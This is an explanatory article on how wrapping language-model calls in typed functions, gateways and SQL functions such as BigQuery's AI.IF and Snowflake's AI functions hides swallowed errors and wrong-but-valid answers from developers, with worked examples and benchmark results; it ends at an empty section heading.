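# How wrapping language model calls in ordinary software interfaces hides their failures from developers

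## What does it mean to put a language model behind an ordinary function call?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Most people use one in a chat window, but other software can call one too. A shop might use a model to sort every customer message, and a bank might use one to pull dates and amounts out of letters, with no person reading the model's replies. These programs call the model through an API (application programming interface), usually over the internet and for a fee. An API is a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another.

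Such calls have become common. GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2025), counted more than 1.1 million public projects that use a software kit for calling language models. Developers created 693,867 of them in the previous twelve months, 178% more than in the year before. The count excludes private projects, which received 81.5% of all contributions on GitHub, and doesn't separate experiments from working products.

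A developer can call a language model directly or through a wrapper. A wrapper is any software layer (a library, a decorated function, a SQL function, a gateway) that calls the model on the developer's behalf and returns an ordinary value. The line of code that runs the model can then look just like a line that adds two numbers.

### One task, written two ways

Consider a function for a support desk. It takes a ticket, meaning the text of a customer's message, and returns one of five categories: billing, delivery, returns, account or other. Today's ticket reads: "You charged me twice for the kettle, and it still hasn't come." As a direct call in the programming language Python, the function might look like this:

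```python
def classify(ticket):
    prompt = (
        "Sort this customer message into one of these categories: "
        "billing, delivery, returns, account, other. "
        "Put the category in square brackets.\n\n" + ticket
    )
    response = client.responses.create(
        model=MODEL, input=prompt, temperature=0
    )
    reply = response.output_text    # "This is a [billing] problem."
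    return re.search(r"\[(\w+)\]", reply).group(1)
```

The prompt is the full text that goes to the model in one call, including whatever the software adds to the developer's own words. Here the software adds only the ticket. The settings are the choice of model and a number called temperature. The reply is free text, so the last line has to parse it, in this case by finding a word between square brackets. *AskIt* (Okuda and Amarasinghe, 2023) uses the same bracket method on product reviews to show what a direct call requires of a developer. The developer has to word the prompt so that the reply is easy to parse, then write a parser that can handle replies that vary anyway.

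Here is the same task as a typed function:

```python
Category = Literal["billing", "delivery", "returns", "account", "other"]

@model_function
def classify(ticket: str) -> Category:
    """Choose the support category for this customer message."""
```

This function has no body. The line that starts with @ is a decorator, which hands the function to other code, in this case a wrapper. When the program calls `classify(ticket)`, the wrapper builds a prompt from the description, the ticket and the list of permitted answers, sends it to the model, checks the reply and returns a single word. The rest of the program uses the same line, `category = classify(ticket)`, for both versions.

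The list of permitted answers now serves as a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and types that a request or an answer must have. Model output that follows a schema is called structured output, and a program can read it directly. A wrapper can request structured output by including the schema in the prompt as an instruction, or enforce it with software that blocks any output that doesn't match the schema.

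### Why the same ticket can get different answers

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Wu, Yang and Murali (2026), in *IMPROMPT*, set out the standard account. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that means "stop". For a prompt *s*, the probability of a whole reply made of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₖ is therefore a product:

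P(reply | *s*) = P(*t*₁ | *s*) × P(*t*₂ | *s*, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₖ | *s*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ₋₁)

Suppose the model assigns the kettle ticket a probability of 0.70 for "billing" and 0.25 for "delivery". Out of a hundred identical calls, about seventy will return "billing" and about twenty-five will return "delivery".

Temperature controls how strongly these odds favour the likeliest tokens. At 0, the software always takes the likeliest token, which removes most of the variation. Zine, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *How Developers Configure LLM Inference*, analysed the Python code of 5,398 GitHub repositories. They found that 0 was the most common temperature for calls to OpenAI's API, but it made up only 27.5% of the values they could read, and another 17.4% were 0.7. Some developers want the variation. Okuda and Amarasinghe, for example, kept the default of 1.0 when they had a model write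 code so that a retry would produce something new.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model's answers more consistent only while the prompt stays the same. Wu and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that small changes in wording can substantially affect the quality and correctness of replies. If a new release of a wrapper rewords its hidden instructions, the prompt changes without any edit to the developer's own files.

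Constrained decoding, the forced kind of structured output, works inside this loop. Wu and colleagues describe a constraint as a test that any string either passes or fails, and constrained decoding returns only strings that pass. For the ticket function, exactly five strings pass. "Billing" and "delivery" both pass, because the test checks only the form of the answer, not whether it is right for the kettle ticket.

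### The levels of wrapping

The table lists several kinds of wrapper, from thinnest to thickest. A program may stack one on top of another.

| Level | What the developer still writes | What the developer still sees |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's client library | The prompt, the settings, the parsing | The raw reply, and errors from the provider |
| Framework that assembles prompts | A template or a short specification | The parsed reply; the full prompt only after looking for it |
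| Function whose body is a description | A name, some types, a sentence or two | A value of the declared type, or an error |
| SQL function | A database query | A column of values |
| Function offered as a tool to an agent | The function and a description of it | The agent's final result |

Even a client library, the code a provider publishes for calling its own API, hides some choices from developers. Zine and colleagues tracked 56 options for OpenAI, and the typical repository set four per call and left the rest at their defaults. The most common combination was the bare minimum of a model and some messages, and the second most common added a length limit and a temperature. Only 30% of these repositories configured structured output or tools anywhere, so in many of the others the program must either extract its answer from free text or pass the text straight to a user. Only a quarter set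 any request controls, such as timeouts.

The study's analysis program could not work out the value of about a quarter of the OpenAI options from the source code, often because the value depended on an environment variable, user input or a project's own wrapper. A colleague reading the same file would get stuck in roughly the same places. A reader also can't tell from the library's name which model replies, because OpenAI's kit can send requests to other companies' models, or to one running on a local machine, if their APIs follow the same format.

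The full prompt does not exist until the program runs. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Peter, a developer building a travel-booking chatbot. Peter writes two sentences of instructions and a line that inserts the customer's record from a database. He can read this template at any time, but the program assembles the prompt for a particular customer only when it makes the call.

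Frameworks take over more of this assembly. In DSPy, for instance, a specification can be as short as "question, context -> answer". The IMPROMPT language of Wu and colleagues goes further and separates the task entirely from how it is carried out. Its compiler can turn the same program into one long prompt or a series of smaller model calls, and Wu and colleagues warn that this choice can change how the model behaves. They expect software to make the choice automatically in future. A developer would then know the task but not how many calls it took or how the prompts were worded.

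The typed ticket function belongs to the third level. AskIt, an early example of that level, works in Python and in TypeScript, a typed relative of JavaScript. For the kettle ticket, a developer would write one sentence and the list of five categories, and AskIt would put together a much longer prompt. The prompt starts with fixed instructions to reply in JSON, a common text format for data, with a "reason" field and an "answer" field. Next come a definition of the expected type and an instruction to explain the answer step by step in the "reason" field. The developer's sentence and the ticket come last.

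AskIt checks that the model's reply contains JSON with an "answer" field whose value matches the expected type. If a check fails, AskIt adds the faulty reply and a correction to the prompt and resends it, repeating this until a reply passes. It then returns only the answer to the caller, without the model's stated reason, the rejected replies or the number of attempts, which are the first things a developer would want when an answer looks odd.

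Okuda and Amarasinghe had good reason for the design. On 50 tasks from a public benchmark collection, it shortened prompts by 16% on average, mostly by removing instructions about format. But AskIt can also hide whether a model runs at all. A developer can have it call the model every time, or have the model write ordinary code once and reuse that code. The calling line is the same in both cases, even though the generated TypeScript code ran about 275,000 times faster than live calls to GPT-4 on a set of school mathematics problems.

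The pattern has since become much easier to use. Willison (2025) described *smartfunc*, a small Python library by Vincent D. Warmerdam. A decorator names the model, the function's description becomes the prompt, and the return type becomes the schema. The library is itself a wrapper around Willison's own library, which uses plugins to call models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. Meaning-typed programming, a research approach, needs no description and builds the prompt from the names and types in the code. The library Strands AI Functions adds checks that the returned value must pass.

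Symbolica's *@agentic*, a current commercial version, also uses a described function with an empty body, but it has more optional settings. A developer can supply a system prompt (standing instructions that go with every call), cap the length of the output, or name a model. If the developer doesn't name a model, the function runs on GPT-4.1, and that name appears nowhere in the developer's code. Another setting keeps the history from one call to the next, so the model can receive a different prompt the second time the function is called on the same ticket. By default, however, a listener logs the function's activity and chat history, and developers can replace the listener with their own or switch it off.

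Data platforms such as Snowflake and Google's BigQuery now include functions that call a language model from SQL, the standard language for database queries. An analyst could write `SELECT classify(message) FROM tickets`, and if the table has forty thousand rows, the model's forty thousand answers come back as a column of words that looks like any other column. The analyst may never have written a prompt or chosen a temperature, and would have to open individual tickets to find out that one had gone to the wrong queue.

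At the last level, the caller is a model. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, often by calling tools, which are functions the developer makes available to it. Symbolica lets a developer pass in almost anything from a Python program as a tool, including functions and database connections, and a configuration file can add tools from outside servers that the developer did not write. Once `classify` is one of these tools, the model decides when to call it and what text to pass in, and the category goes back to the model for use in its next step. This can all happen without a person seeing the text or the category.

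### What it takes to know that a call failed

Being aware of a failure means knowing that a call failed, which call it was, and enough about the cause to act. People often know one of these without the others. A chart might show that 2% of yesterday's calls failed without identifying them. A ticket number identifies the call, but finding the cause usually takes the prompt as sent, the settings and the reply. Liang and colleagues define a run as a single execution of a prompt with one set of input values, and the run configuration as everything passed to the API besides the prompt. To explain a failure, a developer generally has to recover a particular run, not just the template in a source file.

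The crude direct version of `classify` does rather well here. If the model replies "I'd call this billing", without brackets, the search on the last line finds nothing and Python halts with an error. The developer can see which ticket the program stopped on and find the text that caused the error in `reply`. This is an explicit error, a failure that some layer detects and reports. Timeouts, refusal codes and exceeded quotas are also explicit errors, as long as the report reaches the developer.

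The wrapper may hide a failure that the provider reported. Suppose the provider's service times out, and the wrapper catches the error and returns "other" so that the program can continue. Since "other" is one of the five valid categories, nothing in the data distinguishes this ticket from one that really belongs there.

Now suppose that every part of the call works and the function returns "delivery". The desk's rule is that double charges go to billing, so this is a wrong value. A wrong value is an answer that has the required type and format but is false or does not answer the request. No layer detected an error, so there was no error report to suppress.

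Swallowed errors and wrong values are both silent failures, meaning that no signal of the failure reaches a person who could act on it. If some layer swallowed an error, changing the wrapper can let the signal through. A wrong value comes with no signal, so someone has to create one by comparing the answer with something outside the call.

Typed wrappers do catch some mistakes that direct calls miss. If the model replies "[refund]", the bracket search accepts it and adds a sixth category to the program, whereas the typed version rejects it. But a type check doesn't test whether a value of the right type is correct, as Okuda and Amarasinghe found when they had a model write 50 small functions. One was supposed to produce the Fibonacci numbers up to *n*, but the first Python version went up to *n* + 1. The code ran, and only the numbers were wrong. AskIt rejected it because they had supplied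 a worked example with the right answer, and it took seven retries to get a version that matched.

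## Which errors does the wrapper hide?

A swallowed error usually starts as a usable report, such as a status code or an exception, which some layer between the model and the developer then discards. This can happen at several points in a single call, and a program that runs a typed function on top of a gateway (a service that forwards requests to many companies' models through one API) may pass through most of them.

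### One ticket's path through a wrapper

When the program calls `classify(ticket)`, the wrapper assembles the prompt. If a database fault has left the ticket blank, the model receives the instructions and the five categories but no message. A wrapper that enforces the schema still makes the model pick one of the five, since none of them means "there is nothing here". Anyone reading the prompt would notice the missing message, but the function returns only the category.

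The next step is to choose a model and a company to run it. Several hosting companies may offer the same model, and the gateway OpenRouter picks one at random for each request, weighted by price, speed and reliability. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, a host can receive a request even if it doesn't support all the requested settings, and it ignores the ones it doesn't support. A developer who sets the temperature to 0 to get consistent answers may therefore reach a host that ignores that setting. OpenRouter favours hosts that support a requested output format, but if none of the model's hosts supports it, the request goes ahead without the format. Developers can prevent both problems by setting `require_parameters` to true, but it is false by default.

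Other gateways handle the same mismatch differently. According to LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params*, LiteLLM raises an exception by default and drops the setting only if the developer has asked it to. LangWatch's gateway drops settings that merely tune the output, and reports the drop both on the response and in the trace, the stored record of the request's steps. If the answer depends on the setting, the gateway refuses the request and names the setting in the error. Gateways can therefore detect the mismatch, and the three products differ mainly in whom they notify.

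A gateway can also silently ignore settings. LiteLLM's *v1.100.0* release notes describe routing settings that developers had put in the wrong part of a configuration file. LiteLLM used to accept these settings without reading them, but it now rejects them.

A long ticket may not fit into the model's context window, which is the number of tokens the model can process at once. According to OpenRouter's *Message Transforms*, the request then normally fails with an error that suggests shortening the text. If a feature called context compression is on, OpenRouter instead cuts text from the middle of the prompt until the rest fits, on the grounds that models make less use of the middle. Compression is on by default for models with a window of 8,192 tokens or less. When it is on, OpenRouter looks for a model whose window is at least half the size the request needs, so about half of a long prompt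 may be cut. If a customer pastes in a long email thread and mentions the double charge halfway down, the model may read only about the late kettle.

If the host returns an error, OpenRouter tries another host by default. Retries are useful, but they hide how often the first attempt fails. If each attempt fails independently with probability *f* and the wrapper makes up to *k* attempts, the developer sees a failure rate of *f*ᵏ. With *f* at 8% and three attempts, that is about 0.05%. If the service deteriorates until 30% of attempts fail, the developer still sees a failure rate of only 2.7%.

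Retries work best when failures are independent of each other. An overloaded server may well recover by the second attempt, but a message that triggers a safety filter will probably trigger it again. Retries therefore remove most of the random failures and leave the ones caused by the text itself.

A wrapper that runs out of retries may use a fallback, such as another model. The LiteLLM configuration file has a general fallback setting and a separate one for requests that a model refuses under its content policy. The second setting can send a request to a larger model after a smaller one refuses it. Someone has to configure this, but it may not be the developer who wrote `classify`. That developer receives "billing" and doesn't learn that the first model refused, perhaps because the message contained a threat that someone at the shop should read.

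The wrapper parses the model's reply, tries to repair it if necessary, and may discard the replies it rejected, as AskIt does. A schema can also hide the fact that information is missing. Google Cloud's *The AI.GENERATE function* explains that developers can mark a field as NOT NULL so that it always contains a value, even when the source text lacks the information. That value may be the word "unknown", but it may also be something the model inferred.

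If nothing has produced a usable answer, the wrapper must either raise an error or return a default value. The support desk's wrapper returned "other". SQL functions generally return NULL, the SQL marker for a missing value. NULL is better because it can't be confused with a real answer, but it doesn't show why the call failed, and queries easily drop it.

### AI.IF in BigQuery

Google's BigQuery has a function called AI.IF, which asks a Gemini model whether a condition holds for each row. An analyst could use it to find negative product reviews:

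```sql
SELECT review
FROM reviews
WHERE AI.IF(('This review is negative: ', review));
```

According to Google Cloud's *The AI.IF function*, the function returns NULL if the model call fails for any reason, such as an exceeded quota or an unavailable model. An optional argument, `max_error_ratio`, lets the analyst limit the share of rows that can fail. At 0.05, the query fails if more than 5% of rows fail, and the error message lists the most frequent causes. The default is 1.0, which never stops a query because no more than 100% of rows can fail. A separate rule makes the query fail if every row does. If a query filtered 10,000 reviews and 9,999 of the calls failed, it would still finish normally and return at most one review.

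In the query above, BigQuery also chooses the model to best balance cost and quality, and it restructures the analyst's prompt. The analyst gets a column of reviews with no record of which model processed them or exactly what input it received.

A related function, AI.GENERATE_BOOL, answers the same kind of yes-or-no question but returns a structure with separate fields for the answer and for details of the call, such as the response status and safety ratings. If a call fails, the output includes the error details. Both functions rely on Gemini models, so BigQuery presumably receives much the same information either way. Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview* presents the difference as deliberate. "Managed" functions such as AI.IF have a simpler syntax and return a single value without status information, while "general-purpose" functions give full control and return the details.

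Even when a function returns a status, developers may discard it. AI.GENERATE, the general-purpose text function, also returns a status, which is empty if the call succeeded. One of Google Cloud's own examples for it translates news articles and keeps only the result field. Another analyses consumer complaints and explicitly excludes the status and the full response from the output. Both are short demonstrations, but people copy such examples.

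An analyst who wants to see the prompt can turn on logging of full requests and responses, but must do so before the query runs, and separately for each model and region. With AI.IF, the analyst may not know which model BigQuery will choose.

### When a smaller model answers

AI.IF can also evaluate most rows without calling Gemini. In optimized mode, which is still in preview, BigQuery sends a small sample of rows to Gemini, uses the answers to train a much simpler model during the query, and applies that model to most of the table.

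The mode's setting, MINIMIZE_COST, is the default, but a query uses the mode only if it meets the conditions in Google Cloud's *Optimize AI function costs with model distillation*. The rows need embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. An analyst can pass these to the function, or the table may have a column that generates them automatically, which BigQuery then uses without any instruction from the analyst. The input also needs about 3,000 rows, and the analyst must not have chosen the alternative setting, MAXIMIZE_QUALITY. The plain query above supplies no embeddings, so on an ordinary table Gemini handles every row. But if a colleague has set up automatic embeddings on the reviews table, the same query can run on the simpler model.

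The simpler model is currently a logistic regression, according to Google Cloud. It multiplies each number in the embedding *x* by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

P(true | *x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Chung, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *100x Cost & Latency Reduction*, tested the method at Google on a query that searched ten million reviews for positive ones. The query ran 329 times faster and cost 728 times less than with a language model on every row. The answers were not necessarily worse. On a set of 1,115 emails, a logistic regression trained on 200 labelled examples identified spam with 98% accuracy, compared with 96% for the language model.

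The method has more trouble with rare categories, which Chung and colleagues call the core challenge. If 10% of reviews are negative, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 negative ones to learn from, but only about two examples of a complaint that appears in 1% of reviews.

BigQuery checks the simpler model's answers against Gemini's before using the simpler model. The prototype that Chung and colleagues built switched to the language model automatically if the simpler model did too badly. In the current product, the query instead stops by default with an error that explains why, which is less convenient but much easier to notice. BigQuery can still send individual rows to Gemini, for example if their embeddings are missing.

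Optimized mode doesn't support `max_error_ratio`, so an analyst who wants these savings can't also set an error ceiling of 0.05. The number of rows the simpler model handled appears only in the finished job's details, not in the query's results.

### What happens to 10,000 reviews

Suppose the table holds 10,000 reviews, of which 1,000 are negative. The query runs in the ordinary mode, the model judges every review it receives correctly, and 8% of calls fail at random. On average, the result is:

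| | AI.IF returns TRUE | AI.IF returns FALSE | Call fails (NULL) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 920 | 0 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Other reviews | 0 | 8,280 | 720 | 9,000 |
| All reviews | 920 | 8,280 | 800 | 10,000 |

The analyst's query returns 920 reviews. To get the rest, the analyst might put NOT in front of the condition. If the same calls fail again, this second query returns 8,280 reviews, and 800 appear in neither result.

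The reviews disappear because a SQL condition can be TRUE, FALSE or NULL, which here means "unknown". The opposite of unknown is also unknown, so NOT NULL evaluates to NULL. A WHERE clause keeps only rows whose condition is TRUE, so a failed row drops out of both queries. Since the condition isn't part of the output, the analyst doesn't see a column with gaps in it. Only someone who adds the two results together would notice that 800 reviews are missing.

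Small changes to the query change where the failed rows end up. If the query labels each review with `CASE WHEN AI.IF(...) THEN 'negative' ELSE 'other' END`, all 800 failures become "other", which then has 9,080 reviews. The condition `AI.IF(...) IS NOT FALSE` keeps rows where the result is NULL, because unknown is not FALSE. With that condition, the query would return 1,720 reviews as negative, nearly half of them failed calls. A blog post on these functions by the company Paradime recommends this condition, with a comment that wrongly says it filters out NULL.

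If the failures are random, the analyst can still estimate the share of negative reviews. Dividing the 920 negative reviews found by all 10,000 reviews gives 9.2%, which is too low, but dividing by the 9,200 that received an answer gives the correct 10%.

This stops working if negative reviews fail more often than others, and there are reasons to expect that they do. AI.GENERATE returns NULL both when a request fails and when a safety filter blocks a response, and AI.IF may well do the same. Angry reviews are more likely than polite ones to contain abuse or threats. Very long reviews can exceed a model's token limit, which is why Snowflake, another data platform, offers a function that counts tokens in advance. Google Cloud says BigQuery has a built-in retry mechanism, so a disproportionate share of the remaining failures may be caused by the text itself.

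Let *p* be the true share of negative reviews, *a* the failure rate for negative reviews and *b* the failure rate for all others. The share of negatives among the answered reviews is then:

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

This equals *p* only if *a* and *b* are the same (leaving aside tables where all reviews or none are negative). Suppose 300 of the 1,000 negative reviews fail and 500 of the other 9,000. The total is still 800 failures, or 8%, but the filter now returns only 700 reviews, and the estimated share of negatives falls to 7.6%. The analyst can't tell from the overall failure rate which situation applies. The shop could lose 30% of its negative reviews, including the angriest ones, and conclude that its customers were happier than they are.

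### Why Snowflake stopped raising errors

Until recently, Snowflake's AI functions, unlike BigQuery's, stopped the whole query with an error if they couldn't process a row. Snowflake has since changed most of them to return NULL instead, so that a query can finish even if some rows fail.

Even if only one call in 10,000 fails, a query over 10,000 rows has a 63% chance of hitting at least one failure. Under the old behaviour, a single unreadable review would have stopped the analyst from getting the other 9,999 answers. At a failure rate of 8%, a query of this size would almost never finish.

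Snowflake made the change in stages. In December 2025, it announced that users could choose to continue past errors in three functions, but stopping was still the default (*Error handling for Cortex AI Functions*, 2025). According to Snowflake's *2026_02 Bundle (Generally enabled)* (2026), continuing past errors was available for testing in March 2026 and became the default in April. In May it became permanent, and administrators can no longer switch it off. Snowflake rated the impact of this change "Low".

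A second round covers two more functions, AI_EMBED and AI_SIMILARITY. Snowflake says fatal errors will still stop a query. The change has been on by default since October 2026, according to Snowflake's *2026_07 Bundle (Enabled by default)* (2026), and Snowflake rates its impact "Medium". Administrators can opt out for now.

To see error details, users can set an optional argument, `return_error_details`, to TRUE. The function then returns an object with two fields, `value` and `error`, one of which is always NULL. A helper function, AI_THROW_IF_ERROR, restores the old behaviour by turning the recorded error back into one that stops the query. Snowflake still provides the error information, but users now have to ask for it. Previously, they had to ask for NULL on failure by calling an older function, TRY_COMPLETE, which otherwise did the same job as COMPLETE. Anyone reading the query could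 see from the function's name which behaviour the author had chosen.

The new default also applies to mistakes that have nothing to do with a particular row. In one of Snowflake's examples, the query asks for a translation into a language with the nonexistent code "xx". This query used to raise an error but now returns NULL, even though its only row has failed. In a larger table, the same typo would produce NULL for every row. Another example translates a table of comments and keeps only the rows `WHERE translation_result IS NOT NULL`, which drops the failed rows from the results. A scheduled query written in 2025 to stop on an error will now run to the end with some answers missing, although nobody has edited it.

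Snowflake's *AI_FILTER* describes an optimization that runs automatically on suitable queries that use the filter function. It makes them two to ten times faster and, according to the company, has minimal impact on quality. Customers have to contact an account manager to turn it off.

### What swallowed errors have done in ordinary software

Programs hid errors long before language models existed. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 serious failures in five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines. It classed 48 of them as catastrophic because they cut off all or most users or lost most of the users' data. In 92% of those 48, the software correctly reported an error that need not have been fatal, but the code meant to handle it did the wrong thing.

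A quarter of the catastrophic failures happened because careless code ignored the error, or only logged it, and carried on. In one case, the database HBase was splitting a table that had grown too large. It removed the record of the old table section, but then the split failed and the code only logged "split failed", so the data was lost. The developers fixed the bug by adding a retry.

Stopping at every error isn't safe either. In another 8% of the catastrophic failures, the code caught a broad class of errors and shut everything down. One such handler was meant only for mismatched software versions, but it shut down every storage machine in the cluster after a brief glitch in a central server. This somewhat supports Snowflake's view that one bad row shouldn't stop a whole query.

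The 92% figure doesn't carry over directly to model calls. Yuan and colleagues studied bug reports, so they never saw the many errors that programs handled correctly. Among the 150 failures that weren't catastrophic, only 25% involved bad error handling. Catastrophic failures were mostly easy to notice, since machines stopped, hung or lost data. A filter that returns 920 reviews instead of 1,000 is closer to what they classed as an incorrect result. Only one of the 44 incorrect results was catastrophic, and these failures were in the study because a user had noticed the problem and reported it.

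## Why can a call succeed and still be wrong?

When a call labels the kettle ticket "delivery", the request has gone through and the answer has the right format, but the label is wrong. Developers need different kinds of checks for whether the request went through, whether the answer has the right format, and whether it is correct.

| Kind of success | What checks it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
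| Delivery | Status codes, timeouts, error rates | A complete reply to a damaged prompt |
| Format | Parsers, types, schemas | "Delivery" for a double charge |
| Correctness | A comparison with something outside the call, such as a labelled answer or the source document | Mistakes in whatever it compares the answer with |

Checks that a response arrived and has the right format mostly come with the software, but someone has to build the check that it is correct, and that usually takes labelled examples or a person's time.

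### What monitoring counts as success

A web server reports the outcome of each request with a status code. A code of 200 means the server handled the request, 429 means the client has sent too many requests, and codes of 500 and above mean something failed on the server. Monitoring tools turn these codes into error rates and alert someone when a rate climbs.

In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) point out that these tools define success at the transport level, so a prompt reply with a status code of 200 counts as a success whatever text it contains. They sort the failures of model gateways into "loud" ones, which standard monitoring detects, and "silent" ones, which return 200 and pass every health check.

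One of the silent failures appeared during a test of how well conversations carry over from one provider to another. The proxy, the program that passed requests on to the providers, kept the histories of all conversations in shared memory. For each request, it read a history, waited for the model's reply and wrote the updated history back. If two requests overlapped, the slower one could overwrite what the faster one had saved, and pieces of one conversation could end up in the prompt for another. With five conversations at once, a score for how well they kept their context was nearly perfect. With a hundred, the score fell to about 28%, even though every request still returned 200, the HTTP status code for success.

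The model didn't cause this failure, because it answered the prompt it received. But a developer who saw only the replies would probably have blamed the model.

The other silent failure was reported in LiteLLM's public bug tracker. A model called two tools at once, and the gateway gave both calls the same index number. The program receiving them joined the two sets of arguments into one string, which was no longer valid JSON, and saved it in the conversation history. An error appeared only on the next turn, when the program sent the damaged history back, and it led the developers to look for a network problem. LiteLLM has since fixed the bug.

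The catalogue can't show how common silent failures are, because it has only five entries and Pandey and Singh found two of them with a test they built to stress this kind of software. They also reserved a category for changes in a model's behaviour, such as a provider quietly switching to a smaller model, but left it empty. Complaints about such changes were widespread, but none of the reports they found on the gateways' issue trackers had a verifiable cause. This isn't surprising, since the evidence would usually be on the provider's servers.

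Engineers who run cloud services call the wider problem a gray failure. AWS's *Gray failures* defines it by "differential observability", which means that different parties observe the same failure differently. AWS's *Detecting gray failures with outlier detection in Amazon CloudWatch Contributor Insights* describes the typical case, in which a few customers report a problem but the monitoring shows no clear sign of one.

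Even users may not notice when a model call returns a wrong answer. Someone whose web page won't load knows something is broken, but the customer who paid twice for a kettle notices only that the shop is slow to reply. Meanwhile, the developer's chart shows that 100% of calls succeeded.

### How constrained decoding guarantees the format

A schema closes part of this gap, and constrained decoding makes the model follow it. According to *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), the provider first compiles the schema into a grammar, such as a finite-state automaton, which defines what may come next at every point in a reply. As the model writes, the software looks up which tokens could still lead to a valid reply, sets the probability of all others to zero and scales up the rest to sum to 1.

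Let *s* be the prompt, *y* the reply so far and *A*(*y*) the set of permitted next tokens. A permitted token *t* then has the probability:

P′(*t* | *s*, *y*) = P(*t* | *s*, *y*) / Σ P(*u* | *s*, *y*), summed over all *u* in *A*(*y*)

Any token that would break the schema has a probability of zero. If the model finishes its reply before it reaches the token limit, the reply must match the schema.

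Suppose that each category for the blank ticket in the previous section is a single token. Without constraints, the model might have a 90% chance of starting a sentence such as "There is no message here", a 4% chance of choosing "other", a 3% chance of choosing "billing", and a 1% chance of choosing each of the remaining three categories. Constrained decoding rules out the sentence and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.10, so "other" rises to 40%, "billing" to 30%, and "delivery", "returns" and "account" to 10% each.

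Given an empty ticket, the hand-written version of `classify` would have stopped with an error about nine times out of ten. The constrained version always returns a category, and 60% of the time that category sends the ticket to a specialist team.

Blocking tokens one at a time can also change which valid answer the model gives. Park and colleagues demonstrated this distortion in earlier research cited in *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a customer writes that the courier has sent the kettle back to the depot. The right category is "delivery", because "returns" is for customers who send things back. The model is most likely to answer "returned to sender", so its first token is "return" with a probability of 50%, or "delivery" with 20%. After "return", it would continue with "ed" 98% of the time and "s" only 2%. The complete answer "returns"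 therefore has a probability of 1%, a twentieth of the probability of "delivery".

The software can't block "return", however, because "returns" begins with it. If no other likely token can start a category, the probability of "return" becomes 0.50 / 0.70, or about 71%. The only permitted next token is "s", so the function will output "returns" in about 71% of calls, although the model gave "delivery" twenty times the probability of "returns".

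A bigger problem than these distortions is that the software checks only the form of the answer. A schema can require an invoice total to be a positive number, but it can't check that the total matches the invoice.

A schema also cannot express some rules about format. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, used Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, to test whether a reply was internally consistent. One check compared the entity count given in a reply with the number of entities listed there. The schema language has no equivalent for such checks, so a program has to run them after the reply arrives.

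Verma also found the opposite problem, an answer with sensible content in the wrong format. The schema required identifiers to start with a letter, but a GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue` for an entity named after a street address. The model could have put "building" in front to meet this requirement, but the task didn't include that instruction.

### How often the values are right

Singh and colleagues measured the difference between format and content in April 2026, with 21 models. Each test gave a model a text, a question and a schema, and compared its reply with an answer that people had prepared and another model had cross-checked. The texts came from Wikipedia, from scanned and other PDF documents, and from recorded meetings. The models received all documents as text and all meetings as transcripts, so that poor image or audio processing wouldn't lower their scores.

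The main score was the share of values that exactly matched the expected ones. A second score gave partial credit for shared words. The table shows the model with the most exact matches for each type of source.

| Source | Tests | Best model | Replies that fit the schema | Exact values | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Text from document images | 209 | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 83.7% |
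| Meeting transcripts | 115 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 46.4% |

The gap is clearest with GPT-5.4. On the Wikipedia texts, 99.97% of its replies fit the schema, but only 82.5% of its values matched, and fewer than half of its replies matched in full. In one meeting, the speakers gave a product's target age as 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35", a mistake no one could have found without checking the transcript.

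The scoring is strict, though, and some values marked wrong were acceptable. A model that answered "United States" instead of "American" got no credit. A model that listed the right items in a different order lost the points for every item that had moved, even where order didn't matter. Replies that broke the schema scored zero throughout.

One of the published examples suggests that the highest achievable score may be well below 100%. The question is whether two film directors have the same nationality. The schema has fields for two names, two nationalities, a true-or-false answer and a line of reasoning. A model is very unlikely to match the reasoning word for word. If that field counts like the others, a model that gets every fact right would score five out of six, or 83%.

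Singh and colleagues also switched reasoning off wherever they could, so most models had to answer without first working through the problem. They argue that companies usually run extraction this way. The lack of reasoning may explain why GPT-5.4 scored only 1.5 percentage points higher than the much older GPT-4.1 across all three sources. Providers have released stronger models since, and a model that can reason about a long transcript would probably do better than 23.7%.

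The exact percentages therefore don't reliably show how often a current model gets a value wrong. The benchmark is better evidence that a high format score is a poor predictor of correct content. Gemma-4-31B, for example, matched the schema less often than most models on Wikipedia texts and came eleventh for exact values, but it led on document images.

In August 2026, Verma tested newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but checked only the format of their output. Verma put the schema in the prompt and did not use constrained decoding. On one set of questions, Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts to complete a three-step task, so it almost never had to retry. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96 attempts.

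In 681 of the 1,126 failed attempts, the model made the trivial mistake of wrapping its JSON in the marks that programmers use to set off code. Removing the marks fixed only 48% of these replies. Most of the others also exceeded a length limit, but the error message hadn't mentioned this because the check had stopped at the marks. Even an explicit error may therefore describe only the first fault the check finds.

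### What changes when a provider enforces the schema

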